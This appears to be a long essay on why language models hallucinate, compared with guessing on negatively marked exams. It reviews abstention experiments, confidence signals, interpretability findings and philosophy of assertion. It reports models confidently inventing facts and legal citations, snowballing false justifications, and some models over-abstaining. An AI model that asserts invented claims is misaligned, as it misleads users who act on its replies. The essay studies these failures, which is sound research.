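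Without the rubric, GPT-5-mini seems to have left blank mostly questions it would have got wrong. It answered about 37 questions per hundred and got 43% of those right. With the rubric, it answered about 62 more per hundred but got only about 6 more right, so roughly 9% of the added answers were correct. Some of its other answers may have changed between the two runs, but hardly enough to explain the gap between 43% and 9%.

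Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. It had abstained on about a third of the questions, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the rubric included an instruction to guess.

This is close to what a sensible student does after learning that blanks earn nothing. It also counts against the claim that language models are always in exam mode, because GPT-5-mini answered far fewer questions before it was told it was taking an exam with zero marking. However, "Never abstain" is an instruction as well as a marking rule, and a model can follow an instruction without considering how likely its answer is to be right.

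### The two-answer safeguard under a stated rule

The safeguard described earlier, which abstains when a model's two answers disagree, lowered accuracy for all four leading models. Kalai and colleagues tested whether it would still look like a bad idea under open rubrics. Abstaining is pointless when the stated penalty is zero, so in that case they had the model choose the better of its two answers. The table gives average marks per question before and after they added the safeguard.

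| Model | Zero marking, not told | Zero marking, told | Penalty 1, not told | Penalty 1, told |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

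When the models were told the marking rule, the safeguard raised every score, including those at penalties of 3 and 9. Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics would consistently encourage developers to adopt it. The result with no penalty for errors is weaker support for this than it looks, because the version of the safeguard that raised accuracy never abstains. With a penalty of 1, the safeguard raised scores whether or not the models were told about the penalty, so the benefit there came from the marking rather than from announcing it.

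In the same table, telling GPT-5 about the penalty raised its score from 0.05 to 0.18, while the safeguard alone raised it to 0.28. The safeguard also did better for Gemini 3 Pro, and the two methods were about equal for the other models. When a model's two answers to a question disagree, it probably can't answer reliably, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro evidently made less use of this uncertainty than they could have when deciding on their own whether to answer.

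### Penalties of up to 100 marks

Other researchers have stated only the penalty and left the model to work out the threshold, as a student has to. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 leading models school mathematics problems, medical exam questions and the graduate science questions of GPQA. They told the models the penalty for a wrong answer (1, 5, 25 or 100), allowed them to abstain and asked them to maximise their expected score.

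The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong, and raising the penalty made almost no difference. At a penalty of 100 marks per wrong answer, a model with 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones scores −910, while a model that abstains on every question scores zero. Models trained to reason before answering did no better, and some became less accurate as the penalty rose.

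Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that prompts cannot override training that rewards any answer over none. The SimpleQA results suggest that this conclusion is too strong, since GPT-5 and Grok 4 gave far fewer wrong answers once they had a rule. The rubric's ready-made threshold may explain some of the difference, and so may the type of question. A model can always calculate something for a mathematics problem or pick a letter on a multiple-choice question, but it may have no information about the career of an obscure Mexican general.

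Ordinary exam penalties are usually too small to test whether models guess less when told that errors lose marks. Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, scored four open models on 1,552 questions from Spain's exam for specialist medical training. A wrong answer there loses a third of what a right one earns, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 25%. The researchers did not tell the models about the penalty. Even the models' least confident answers were right more than 25% of the time, so the models would have gained nothing by abstaining.

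*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) also gives a reason not to read too much into low abstention. It let 31 models abstain on multiple-choice questions and scored them with the standard correction for guessing. GPT-5 models rarely abstained, while some weaker open models, such as Command-R+, often did. Rarely abstaining was the better policy under that scoring, as it was on the old SAT. The models abstained more on the hardest of the three question sets than on the other two, so their abstentions were related to difficulty.

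### Acting on stated confidence

A model that answers every question even at a penalty of 100 may still be following the rule, if it is more than 99% sure of each answer. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore asked models how confident they were as well as whether they wanted to answer. They told the models the penalty, which ranged from 0.1 to 100, and calculated how often the models' decisions followed the rule, given their stated confidence.

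The models' decisions and stated confidence changed little as the penalty rose. They fit the rule well at penalties up to 5, but much less well from 10 upwards. This would be expected if the models always answer and usually give their confidence as 85% or 90%. Under the rule, the confidence needed to answer is 83% at a penalty of 5, so such a model should answer, but it rises to 91% at a penalty of 10, so the model should abstain.

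On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, the ten models' decisions matched the rule between 12% and 62% of the time. GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence was 67%, far below the threshold, but only 26% of its decisions matched. The same model left most of SimpleQA blank without being asked to. Explicitly telling models to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer had a negligible effect.

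So overconfidence cannot be the whole explanation, because these models answered even when the confidence they reported was too low to justify answering. Wang and colleagues then decided for the models whether to answer, by applying the threshold to each model's stated confidence. All ten scores improved. GPT-5-nano's rose from −0.69 to just below zero, on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty.

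However, none of the ten models rose above zero, so leaving every question blank would still have scored higher. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, stated an average confidence of 89% with a calibration error of 0.50. Its score improved from −0.52 to −0.17 when the researchers applied the rule, and the remaining loss came from overconfidence. On this benchmark, the models both misjudged their chances of being right and failed to act on the doubts they reported, although a model's stated confidence may differ from what drives its decisions.

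### The size of the threshold and the wording around it

Moon tested whether the number in the rule has any effect of its own. The main experiment used 500 trivia questions, 12 versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters), and the same rubric as the *Nature* study. Moon varied the threshold and whether the prompt included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the average share of questions on which the models abstained.

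| Prompt | No rule | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Stating a rule made the models abstain more, but a stricter threshold made them abstain slightly less. Adding a line that mentioned the option to abstain pushed abstention above 90% at every threshold. The rise from 20% to 91% was mostly a response to that line rather than to the penalty.

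Other changes of wording affected abstention more than the threshold did. At a threshold of 0.75, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%, and stating the penalty in points produced 24%. Telling the models to say "I don't know" if they did not know the answer, with no threshold, produced 55%.

*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed the correct option from each question, so abstaining was always right. The prompts offered 4 marks for a right answer and took off between half a mark and 2 marks for a wrong one. According to Moon, an instruction to abstain affected the models more than the size of the penalty did.

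The models Moon tested were also inconsistent on individual questions. An examinee who skips a question when the rule requires 50% confidence should also skip it when the rule requires 90%. With the *Nature* wording, the models broke this pattern on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% for one version. Moon acknowledges that stating a threshold might change a model's confidence in its answer, which would make some of these reversals less odd.

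To check whether the models could apply the rule at all, Moon showed each model its own earlier answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. The average score was 0.037, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. It rose to 0.18 when the prompt described a hypothetical quiz with no actual question. Moon reports that Wu and colleagues found something similar with leading models in 2025. Those models chose better when they made the decision on its own or in separate steps than when they had to answer a real question at the same time.

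All 12 versions scored below zero at a threshold of 0.75 with the *Nature* wording. Some larger open models did better, including OLMo 2 32B, which scored 0.33, well above what a blank paper would score. Qwen3-14B responded quite strongly to the threshold when Moon supplied the probability (0.46), but with the extra line its abstention rate rose by only 3.4 points between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The abstention rate didn't change by more than 5 points for any of the eight additional models.

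The leading models in the *Nature* study adjusted more than this, so sensitivity to the threshold may increase with model size or newer training methods. But bigger models can also abstain too often. Moon cites a study by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the instructed threshold was only 10%.

### More blanks and better blanks

A model can score better under negative marking just by answering fewer questions. Suppose it would get 50 of 100 questions right if it answered them all, and each right answer earns 1 mark while each error loses 3. Answering everything scores −100. If it leaves 40 questions blank at random, it gets about 30 right and 30 wrong, and scores about −60. If all 40 blanks fall on questions it would have got wrong, it scores 20. Random blanks therefore gain about 40 marks even if the model can't tell which questions it would get right.

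An early experiment shows that a model can lower its score by leaving the wrong questions blank. For *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023), researchers gave GPT-4 multiple-choice questions from India's JEE engineering exam, with and without the exact marking scheme and permission to skip. Without them, GPT-4 earned 489 marks and lost 181 to penalties, for a total of 308. With them, it earned fewer marks (404) and lost more (206), for a total of 198.

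Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, directly measured whether models abstained on the questions they would have got wrong. Whenever a model abstained, they asked for its best guess anyway, much as Baldiga did with people. They could then calculate what share of its wrong answers and what share of its right answers the model had withheld. The questions came from PopQA, which includes many obscure facts.

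Without special instructions, GPT-5-mini answered 97% of these questions, and 53% of its answers were wrong. When told to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered only 29%, and 22% of those answers were wrong. The instruction eliminated 88% of its wrong answers, but also 53% of its right ones. The same instruction made Llama 3 8B, a small open model, abstain on 99.8% of questions.

The researchers' own prompt asked for a confidence rating, gave the model principles such as making no assumptions without evidence, and stated a marking scheme that gave 1 mark for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. GPT-5-mini answered 56% of the questions and got 36% of those wrong. It abstained less than under the simpler instruction but chose better which questions to skip, withholding 64% of its wrong answers and only 19% of its right ones. With the marking scheme removed from the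 prompt, it answered 76% of the questions and got 43% of those wrong.

Even so, GPT-5-mini was slightly worse than a simple rule at choosing which questions to answer. When Zong and colleagues ranked all its answers by stated confidence and kept the top 56%, only 32% of those were wrong. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B, the full prompt did better than this ranking.

They also tested GPT-5-mini with extreme marking schemes, without the list of principles. With the standard marks, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when p − (1 − p) is above 0.4, where p is the probability of being right. That requires p above 70%. The table gives the threshold for each scheme and what the model did.

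| Marks for right / wrong / abstaining | Threshold | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 / −1 / 0.4 | 70% | 48% | 10% |
| 100 / −1 / 0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 6% |
| 1 / −100 / 0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 9% |
| 1 / −1 / 40 | Never answer | 78% | 32% |

Multiplying the penalty for a wrong answer by 100 had practically no effect, although it should have made the model abstain unless it was almost certain. When the reward for a right answer was multiplied by 100, the model still withheld 40% of its wrong answers, although it should have guessed at nearly everything. Only changing the reward for abstaining made a large difference. Even so, GPT-5-mini still gave two-thirds of its right answers when a blank earned 40 marks and a right answer earned 1, although it should have abstained every time, even when certain.

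Deducting marks for errors and rewarding blanks were therefore not interchangeable for this model, as they would be for an ideal examinee. Moon found that raising the reward for abstaining from 0.5 to 0.9 also had very little effect, and suggests that whether abstaining earns anything matters more than how much it earns.

### Compared with human examinees

Human examinees do not follow the threshold exactly either. When told that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini switched almost completely to guessing, much as Baldiga's participants did. It also behaved the same whether an error lost 1 mark or 100. Alexander's friend Larry ignored the size of the penalty too, though less extremely.

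People tend to leave blanks where a guess would gain marks on average, while leading models tend to answer where a blank would score higher. One would expect the models' mistake from test-takers who learned under zero marking, but also from test-takers who overestimate their knowledge. The results of Wang and colleagues suggest that models have both problems. Neither explanation fits GPT-4o's caution at a 10% threshold or the near-total abstention of some small models.

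The penalties in the human evidence were much milder. Most of the exams described earlier took off half a mark or less for an error, so students lost little by deciding badly whether to answer. The closest human parallel to a penalty of 100 is the decision-analysis class, where most students learned from their classmates' failures not to write zeros. The models in these experiments were given each question separately and never shown a mark, so they could not learn from the penalty in this way.

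## Does a model know when it is guessing?

A student who fills in bubble C at random usually knows that the answer is a guess. Negative marking relies on that knowledge.

A model's equivalent of knowing that it is guessing would be a measurable signal that tends to differ between answers it has the knowledge to support and answers it makes up, and that can affect whether it answers. This need not involve awareness. Researchers have looked for such a signal in four places.

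Researchers can look for signs that a model is guessing in four ways. They can measure the probability that the model gives its answer, which was 0.22% for each date in the birthday example. They can ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, which suggests that it was guessing. Researchers can also ask a model to state its confidence in words. Finally, they can read its activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing a question. They usually do this with a probe, a small program trained to predict from the activations whether the answer is right.

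These signals can disagree. A model may have a fact firmly stored but give a low probability to any one way of wording it. Stated confidence is also generated text, so a model might write "90%" whatever its probabilities are. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* notes that conversation alone cannot distinguish real introspection from invention. In that study, researchers inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model's activations and found that models could sometimes notice and name the concept, so their reports about themselves have at least some basis.

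### Predicting its own successes

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested models with up to 52 billion parameters in two ways. In the first, a model proposed an answer and then judged whether it was true or false. The researchers used the probability it assigned to "true" as its confidence. In the second, they trained a model to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly.

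The true/false judgments separated right answers from wrong ones, and larger models did better. Showing the model several of its other attempts first also helped. The predictions from the question alone worked well on trivia, and they rose when the researchers added a document containing the answer. These predictions were poorly calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of task.

Kadavath and colleagues cautioned that a model making these predictions might be learning how hard a question is in general, rather than whether it has the answer. When they compared two models of similar ability trained on different text, each predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's, but the evidence for self-knowledge was slight.

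Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested the same doubt on 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked each model whether it could answer a question, then compared the models in pairs to see whether the more confident one did better. The difference in confidence predicted almost nothing once they allowed for overall differences in ability. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which ones were hard and differed mainly in how readily they answered yes. Mathematics looked like an exception only because reasoning models tried to solve the problem while assessing whether they could.

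A general sense of difficulty would still help on an exam, since a student who skips whatever looks hard avoids many errors. But Moran and Whiting found that this sense predicted success mostly on questions that either every model or no model could answer, and was of little use on the questions in between.

Models may have more information than they state. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, used a game instead of asking models how confident they were. A model could answer each question or pass it to a teammate whose record it had seen, and the goal was to maximize the team's right answers. Ackerman checked whether models tended to pass the questions they had got wrong in an earlier test, after controlling for visible signs of difficulty such as topic and length. Many did, newer models more than older ones, but the correlation never exceeded 0.3. It was weak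 partly because models tended not to pass questions, even to a teammate that had got everything right.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) showed that an internal signal can change whether a model abstains. They altered the activations of Gemma 3 27B while it answered multiple-choice questions. Shifting the activations towards the pattern typical of high confidence reduced abstention to 7%, and shifting them the opposite way raised it to 66.5%. In GPT-4o, the probability of the chosen answer predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty did.

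GPT-4o still used this information poorly. When it was allowed to abstain, it skipped 57% of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest was only 69%, compared with 64% when it had to answer everything. Yet it gave a right answer a higher probability than a wrong one about 90% of the time. By a rough calculation, if it had skipped the same number of questions by dropping its least probable answers, over 90% of the remaining ones would have been right. The prompt may have affected these results by warning that some questions might have no right answer.

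A similar gap appears in how long models reason. A student who is unsure of an answer can spend longer on it. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) found that models were generally more accurate when they reported higher confidence, but none of them consistently reasoned for longer when their confidence was low. Newer models may be improving in some respects. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports evidence that GPT-5 can describe its own decision processes about as well as people can, which GPT-4o could not, but also that leading models largely fail to express their uncertainty faithfully.

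### When a familiar name switches off "I don't know"

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default. They traced the features, or internal patterns, that were active as the model began its replies. Features that promote a reply such as "I can't answer that" seem to be active from the start of any conversation with a user. If the question contains a name that the model has learned a lot about, other features suppress these refusal features.

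When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered basketball. When they asked about Michael Batkin, a name it did not recognise, it said it could find no record of such an athlete. They then artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, and the model named a seemingly random sport.

The mechanism can misfire when a model recognises a name but lacks the fact. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude gave the title of a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. The familiar name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, which suppressed the model's default of declining to answer. When the researchers turned those features down far enough, Claude declined. A student makes a similar mistake when they recognise a topic from the syllabus and assume they know the answer.

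If this account is right, the risk of hallucination is greatest for names that are familiar enough to stop the model from declining by default but too obscure for it to have learned the details. However, the researchers needed strong interventions to get these effects, and activating the "unknown name" features in a question about Michael Jordan did not make the model decline. They also could not tell whether the model had deeper knowledge of what it knew or was only estimating from the name whether it probably knew the answer.

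Some models seem to have little or no default tendency to decline to answer. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) describes a test in which some models often declined to identify little-known names, while others wrote a confident biography every time.

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before each model wrote anything, they compared the scores of its most likely way to begin an answer and its most likely way to begin an abstention. The higher score predicted whether the model would answer or abstain 97.6% of the time. Relative to answering, abstaining scored higher on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, so the models partly distinguished the two kinds. But answering still scored higher than abstaining on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

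Nguyen and colleagues traced the choice between answering and declining to about 5% of each model's components. Those in earlier layers pushed the model towards answering, while those in later layers pushed it towards declining, often too weakly. Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, had a default tendency to decline, which disappeared when it recognized the subject of the question.

A small classifier that read these components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did. The components therefore contained useful information that the models did not use. That information may not have flagged every wrong answer, because a signal can separate two groups on average and still miss many individual cases. The questions were also unusual, since some had no definite answer and others had the necessary document removed.

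### Recognising a mistake afterwards

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) provides some of the best-known evidence that models can recognise their own false claims. Zhang, Press and colleagues asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes/no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. When asked whether 10,733 is prime, GPT-4 answered no and gave 3 × 3,577 as proof. In a separate conversation, it correctly answered that 10,733 is not divisible by 3.

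The models nearly always began with "yes" or "no", although the questions about primes and flights took several steps to work out. They then wrote an explanation to support that answer. Zhang and colleagues call this snowballing, because an early error leads to others that the model would not otherwise make. When the researchers asked the models about the false claims again in new conversations, GPT-4 recognised 87% as wrong and ChatGPT 67%.

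These figures may overstate how well the models could recognize their own errors. Every claim was false, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. Rejecting a claim later also doesn't show that the model was uncertain when it made the claim. Telling the models to think step by step eliminated the errors about senators and greatly reduced the others, which suggests that the models had answered too early.

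Later studies found much less recognition. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) took errors that models had made naturally in mathematics and factual writing and showed them to the models as if a user had made them. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors. Tsui also planted errors in 14 open models' replies and in users' messages. On average, the models were 64.5% less successful at reaching the right answer when the error was in their own reply than when the same error came from a user. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this gap. The models evidently had an ability to correct errors that they were not using, but it covered few of the errors they made naturally.

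Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, tested whether errors snowball because a first mistake keeps a model from using facts it has learned. They took 111 wrong answers to questions about obscure facts and replaced the first error in each. Substituting the right fact reduced the share of answers with later errors from 92.5% to 48.1%, but substituting a different wrong fact reduced it about as much. When asked for the fact on its own, the models got it right in only two of 111 attempts. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 could check a division even when it had answered the larger question wrongly. The two findings are compatible because GPT-4 could not have worked out an obscure fact in the same way.

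Snowballing still occurs in newer models. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) found that one unsupported claim made the next more likely to be unsupported. In answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, the increase was 8% for the smallest model tested and 71% for the largest.

Reasoning before answering gives a model more chances to catch an error, but the model may still not catch it. *TuringSpace* (2026) examined failures on interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and traced each failure to one wrong belief, such as a misreading of the screen. The models expressed doubt about that belief at least once in 89.4% of attempts but abandoned it in only 7.5%. Because the study examined failures, these figures probably leave out cases where a model corrected itself and succeeded.

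Reasoning can even remove a model's initial doubt. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes an example in which gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, first suggested that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005". The model then invented supporting details, grew more confident and gave a wrong answer.

### Confident errors

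In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well the four kinds of signal distinguish right answers from errors that a model repeated in all 16 attempts at a question, and from errors that varied between attempts. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on trivia. Each figure is the chance that the signal ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than a coin toss.

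| Signal | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the answer | 85% | 62% |
| Model's own true/false judgment | 80% | 68% |
| Agreement between answers | 92% | 52% |
| Probe of activations | 93% | 79% |

As expected, agreement is almost useless for detecting repeated errors, but the other signals also do worse on them. The probe still does fairly well, so some repeated errors come with detectable signs of uncertainty. Larger models made fewer varying errors, but their repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly, so repeated errors made up a larger share of the errors that remained.

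A model can also be confidently wrong about something it gets right in another context. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) took questions that models answered correctly every time and repeated them after a short preamble. Models made errors both after a preamble describing students taking a test on which guessing was better than leaving a blank, and after one imitating a child asking for help with a school project. In the main results, models made between 10% and 40% of the errors with confidence above the level that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The child's request didn't mention marks or guessing, so an invitation to guess cannot explain all of these errors.

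*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) then tested whether the models actually had the knowledge. Adjusting the models' activations removed up to 22% of errors on questions they could otherwise answer, but less than 8% of errors on questions where they seemed to lack the knowledge.

Training text also causes confident errors because, as Sadi and colleagues note, a common falsehood can outrank a rare fact. If nine out of ten texts state the same falsehood, a calibrated model will repeat it in most attempts. But popular misconceptions do not always make models overconfident. Kadavath and colleagues found that large models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common misconceptions, when they could see the answer options.

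Errors in reasoning can also be consistent. GPT-4 got 83% of the questions about primes, senators and flights wrong. Zhang and colleagues found similar error rates when they made its replies more random, so asking again would usually have produced the same wrong answer. Counting errors vary more. DeepSeek-V3 gave both 2 and 3 as the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK", so repeating the question could have revealed the problem.

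### Guesses and mistaken beliefs

These results support a distinction between two kinds of hallucination. In a guess, the model registers uncertainty in at least one of the four signals but gives a specific answer anyway. In a mistaken belief, no signal registers uncertainty. The student who picks bubble C is guessing, while the student who trusted a bad book has a mistaken belief. (*HACK* uses the terms differently. It calls a confident error made without knowledge an "uninformed guess".)

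The boundary between a guess and a mistaken belief is not sharp. A probe may detect uncertainty that the model's probabilities do not show, so a better probe might reveal that an apparent mistaken belief was a guess. Claude's wrong answer about the Karpathy paper falls somewhere in between. Claude did not know the answer, but the familiar name suppressed the mechanism that would normally have made it decline.

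Kalai and colleagues' two-answer safeguard gives a rough idea of how many errors are guesses and how many are mistaken beliefs. It removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers that Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 gave on SimpleQA, because the models answered differently the second time. Mistaken beliefs account for at most about a third of those models' errors, and probably less, since a model can make the same guess twice. Claude Opus 4.5 repeated about two-thirds of its errors, but it had already abstained on about a third of the questions, which may have removed many of its guesses.

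A penalty for wrong answers affects mistaken beliefs and guesses differently. Suppose a model estimates a 95% chance of being right on each of 60 questions and gets 50 of them right. On each of another 40 questions it estimates a 25% chance, and it gets 10 right. The 10 errors in the first group are mistaken beliefs, and the 30 in the second are guesses. The table shows what happens if the model follows the marking rule exactly.

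| Penalty for a wrong answer | Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Total marks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 9 | 60 | 50 | 10 | −40 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the model acts on its estimates of how likely it is to be right, any penalty above a third of a mark eliminates the 30 guesses. The 10 mistaken beliefs remain until the penalty exceeds 19 marks. At that point the model also withholds its 50 right answers, because it gives them the same estimates as the 10 wrong ones. Many of the models tested with stated penalties did not act on their estimates, so a penalty may not eliminate even the guesses.

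Training with the penalty could correct the model's overconfidence. Its estimate for these questions might fall from 95% to 83%, the share it answers correctly. With a penalty of 9, it would then leave all 60 questions blank and score zero instead of −40, but it still couldn't identify the 10 answers it would have gotten wrong.

Finding those errors takes other information, such as a second model's assessment. Tan and colleagues found that different models rarely repeat the same errors. Llama 3.1 70B did so on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error every time. When they had a second model read Llama 3.1 8B's trivia answers and added a probe of its activations, the detection score for repeated errors rose from 79% to 85%.

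## Is a false answer to a user like a guess on an exam paper?

A student who guesses on an exam misleads nobody, because the examiner has the answer key, expects some guesses and asks only to find out what the student knows. A chatbot's user usually asks because they don't know the answer, and may act on the reply. Scientific American describes a lawyer who used ChatGPT in 2023 while researching a legal brief and received citations to cases that did not exist.

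A model may produce a false citation in much the same way as a student guesses at a multiple-choice question, but giving that citation to a lawyer could still be a different kind of act from guessing on an exam.

### Asserting and guessing

In philosophy, a speech act is something people do by speaking, such as promising, asking or apologising. Assertion is the speech act of stating that something is so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* compares it with conjecturing and guessing. All three are right or wrong depending on the facts, but they commit the speaker to different degrees. Someone who asserts a claim must be able to answer "How do you know?" or take the claim back. Someone who conjectures must be able to give some reason, though not a full justification, and someone who guesses doesn't have to give any.

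The best-known account of when people may assert something is Timothy Williamson's knowledge norm, under which they may assert only what they know. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, Williamson compares asserting without knowledge to giving an order without the authority to give it. The norm would explain why "I don't know" is a normal reply to "Is John in his office?", although the question is about John, not about what the person answering knows.

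Williamson's view would also explain a common intuition about lotteries. Suppose the organisers have drawn the winning ticket but nobody has heard the result. Telling a friend "Your ticket did not win" seems wrong to many people, however many tickets there were. If Williamson is right, a high probability is not enough to justify an assertion, and a model that answered only when it was 99% sure could still assert things it had no authority to assert.

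The main rivals to the knowledge norm are less demanding. The truth norm allows people to assert whatever is true, and the justification norm allows them to assert whatever they have good enough reason to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on assertion describes a cat owner who tells a friend "I have a cat at home", unaware that thieves have just taken it. The statement breaks the knowledge and truth norms but meets the justification norm, and it seems proper. Defenders of the stricter norms reply that the owner broke the rule but had a good excuse.

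The table applies the three norms to a citation given to a lawyer and shows the mark the citation would earn on an exam with zero marking.

| Citation | Knowledge norm | Truth norm | Justification norm | Exam mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented, and no such case exists | Broken | Broken | Broken | 0 |
| Invented, but happens to match a real case | Broken | Met | Broken | 1 |
| Copied from a reliable database that contains an error | Broken | Broken | Met | 0 |

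Exam marking follows the truth norm, so a lucky guess earns the same mark as a known answer. Under the other two norms, the lucky citation is improper, though correct, because the model had no grounds for it.

The justification norm is the easiest of the three to apply to a chatbot, because it doesn't require the speaker to believe the claim. Its defenders give the example of a creationist teacher who tells her pupils that humans evolved, because she recognises that the evidence supports it. By this standard, a chatbot's citation could be proper if the evidence supported it, whether or not chatbots have beliefs.

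Mandelkern and Dorst (2021), in *Assertion is Weak*, argue that people often assert things on little evidence and do nothing wrong. If Claire has bought 500 of the 2,000 tickets in an office lottery and everyone else has bought one, a colleague can say "It'll be Claire". The chance that this is right is 25%, the same as for a blind guess among four options. In another example, a game-show contestant admits to not knowing when the Seven Years' War started, except that it was in the 1700s. The host says that the contestant will have to guess, and the contestant replies, "The war started in 1760." (It started in 1756.)

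One could object that the contestant is guessing and the colleague is predicting, so neither is asserting anything. Mandelkern and Dorst don't mind these finer labels, but they point out that anyone who defines assertion by a strict standard has only chosen a definition, not discovered that assertions must meet that standard.

The lawyer has grounds for complaint whichever side is right, because an invented citation comes with no admission that it is a guess and no honest account of where it came from. The game-show contestant has just told the host that he is guessing. The colleague immediately gives the reason for her prediction, "She bought 500 tickets!", so her listener can judge how far to trust it.

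According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sanford Goldberg thinks the standard for assertion varies with what the people in a conversation can reasonably expect of each other, given what they need to know and how good the available information is. The standard is low on a game show but high for a citation in a legal brief, because the brief depends on it and published records would show whether the case exists. A general warning that a chatbot makes mistakes might lower the standard a little, but a lawyer still wouldn't know which citations were guesses.

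### Whether a chatbot can assert anything

This section has so far treated a chatbot's reply as a speech act, which many philosophers dispute. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) reviews the arguments. Critics say that chatbots don't understand their sentences, have no beliefs or intentions, don't keep track of what their listeners think, and are not bound by the norms of assertion. On the other side, chatbots often defend, explain or withdraw a claim when a user challenges it. They also seem to switch between stating facts and other uses of language, such as telling stories. Williams and Bayne point out that people who worry about hallucination already assume that chatbots do both, since they don't mind a false sentence in a short story they asked for.

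Butlin and Viebahn (2025) focus on whether others can penalise a speaker for false claims. In Williams and Bayne's summary, this requires that listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn think that some chatbots may meet the first two requirements, because users learn how reliable a chatbot is and human ratings shape its training, but that current chatbots fail the third because they have no interests to damage. They compare these chatbots to a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough people press a button to report a wrong reading.

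This is close to Alexander's view that models guess because they have no shame. But the lawyer had a reputation to lose, and on all of these accounts he asserted the citations when he put them in a brief.

Williams and Bayne settle on a middle category, "proto-assertion", which they base on how the ability to assert develops. Marsili, in *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, argues that chatbots satisfy different accounts of assertion to different degrees, which would explain why people's intuitions conflict.

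Guessing is a speech act, so if chatbots cannot perform speech acts, they cannot guess in this sense either. The exam comparison would then apply only to how a model produces its answers. But the lawyer would still have received a sentence that reads as a statement of fact, and relying on it would have done the same damage.

### Guess, bluff, confabulation or bullshit

Four common descriptions of false answers make different assumptions about what the speaker knows and intends. The table gives each one's ordinary human meaning.

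| Description | Does the speaker know the answer may be wrong? | What is the speaker trying to do? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shameless guess | Yes | Give the right answer |
| Bluff | Yes | Pass for someone who knows |
| Clinical confabulation | No | Answer honestly |
| Bullshit | Perhaps, but does not care | Make an impression |

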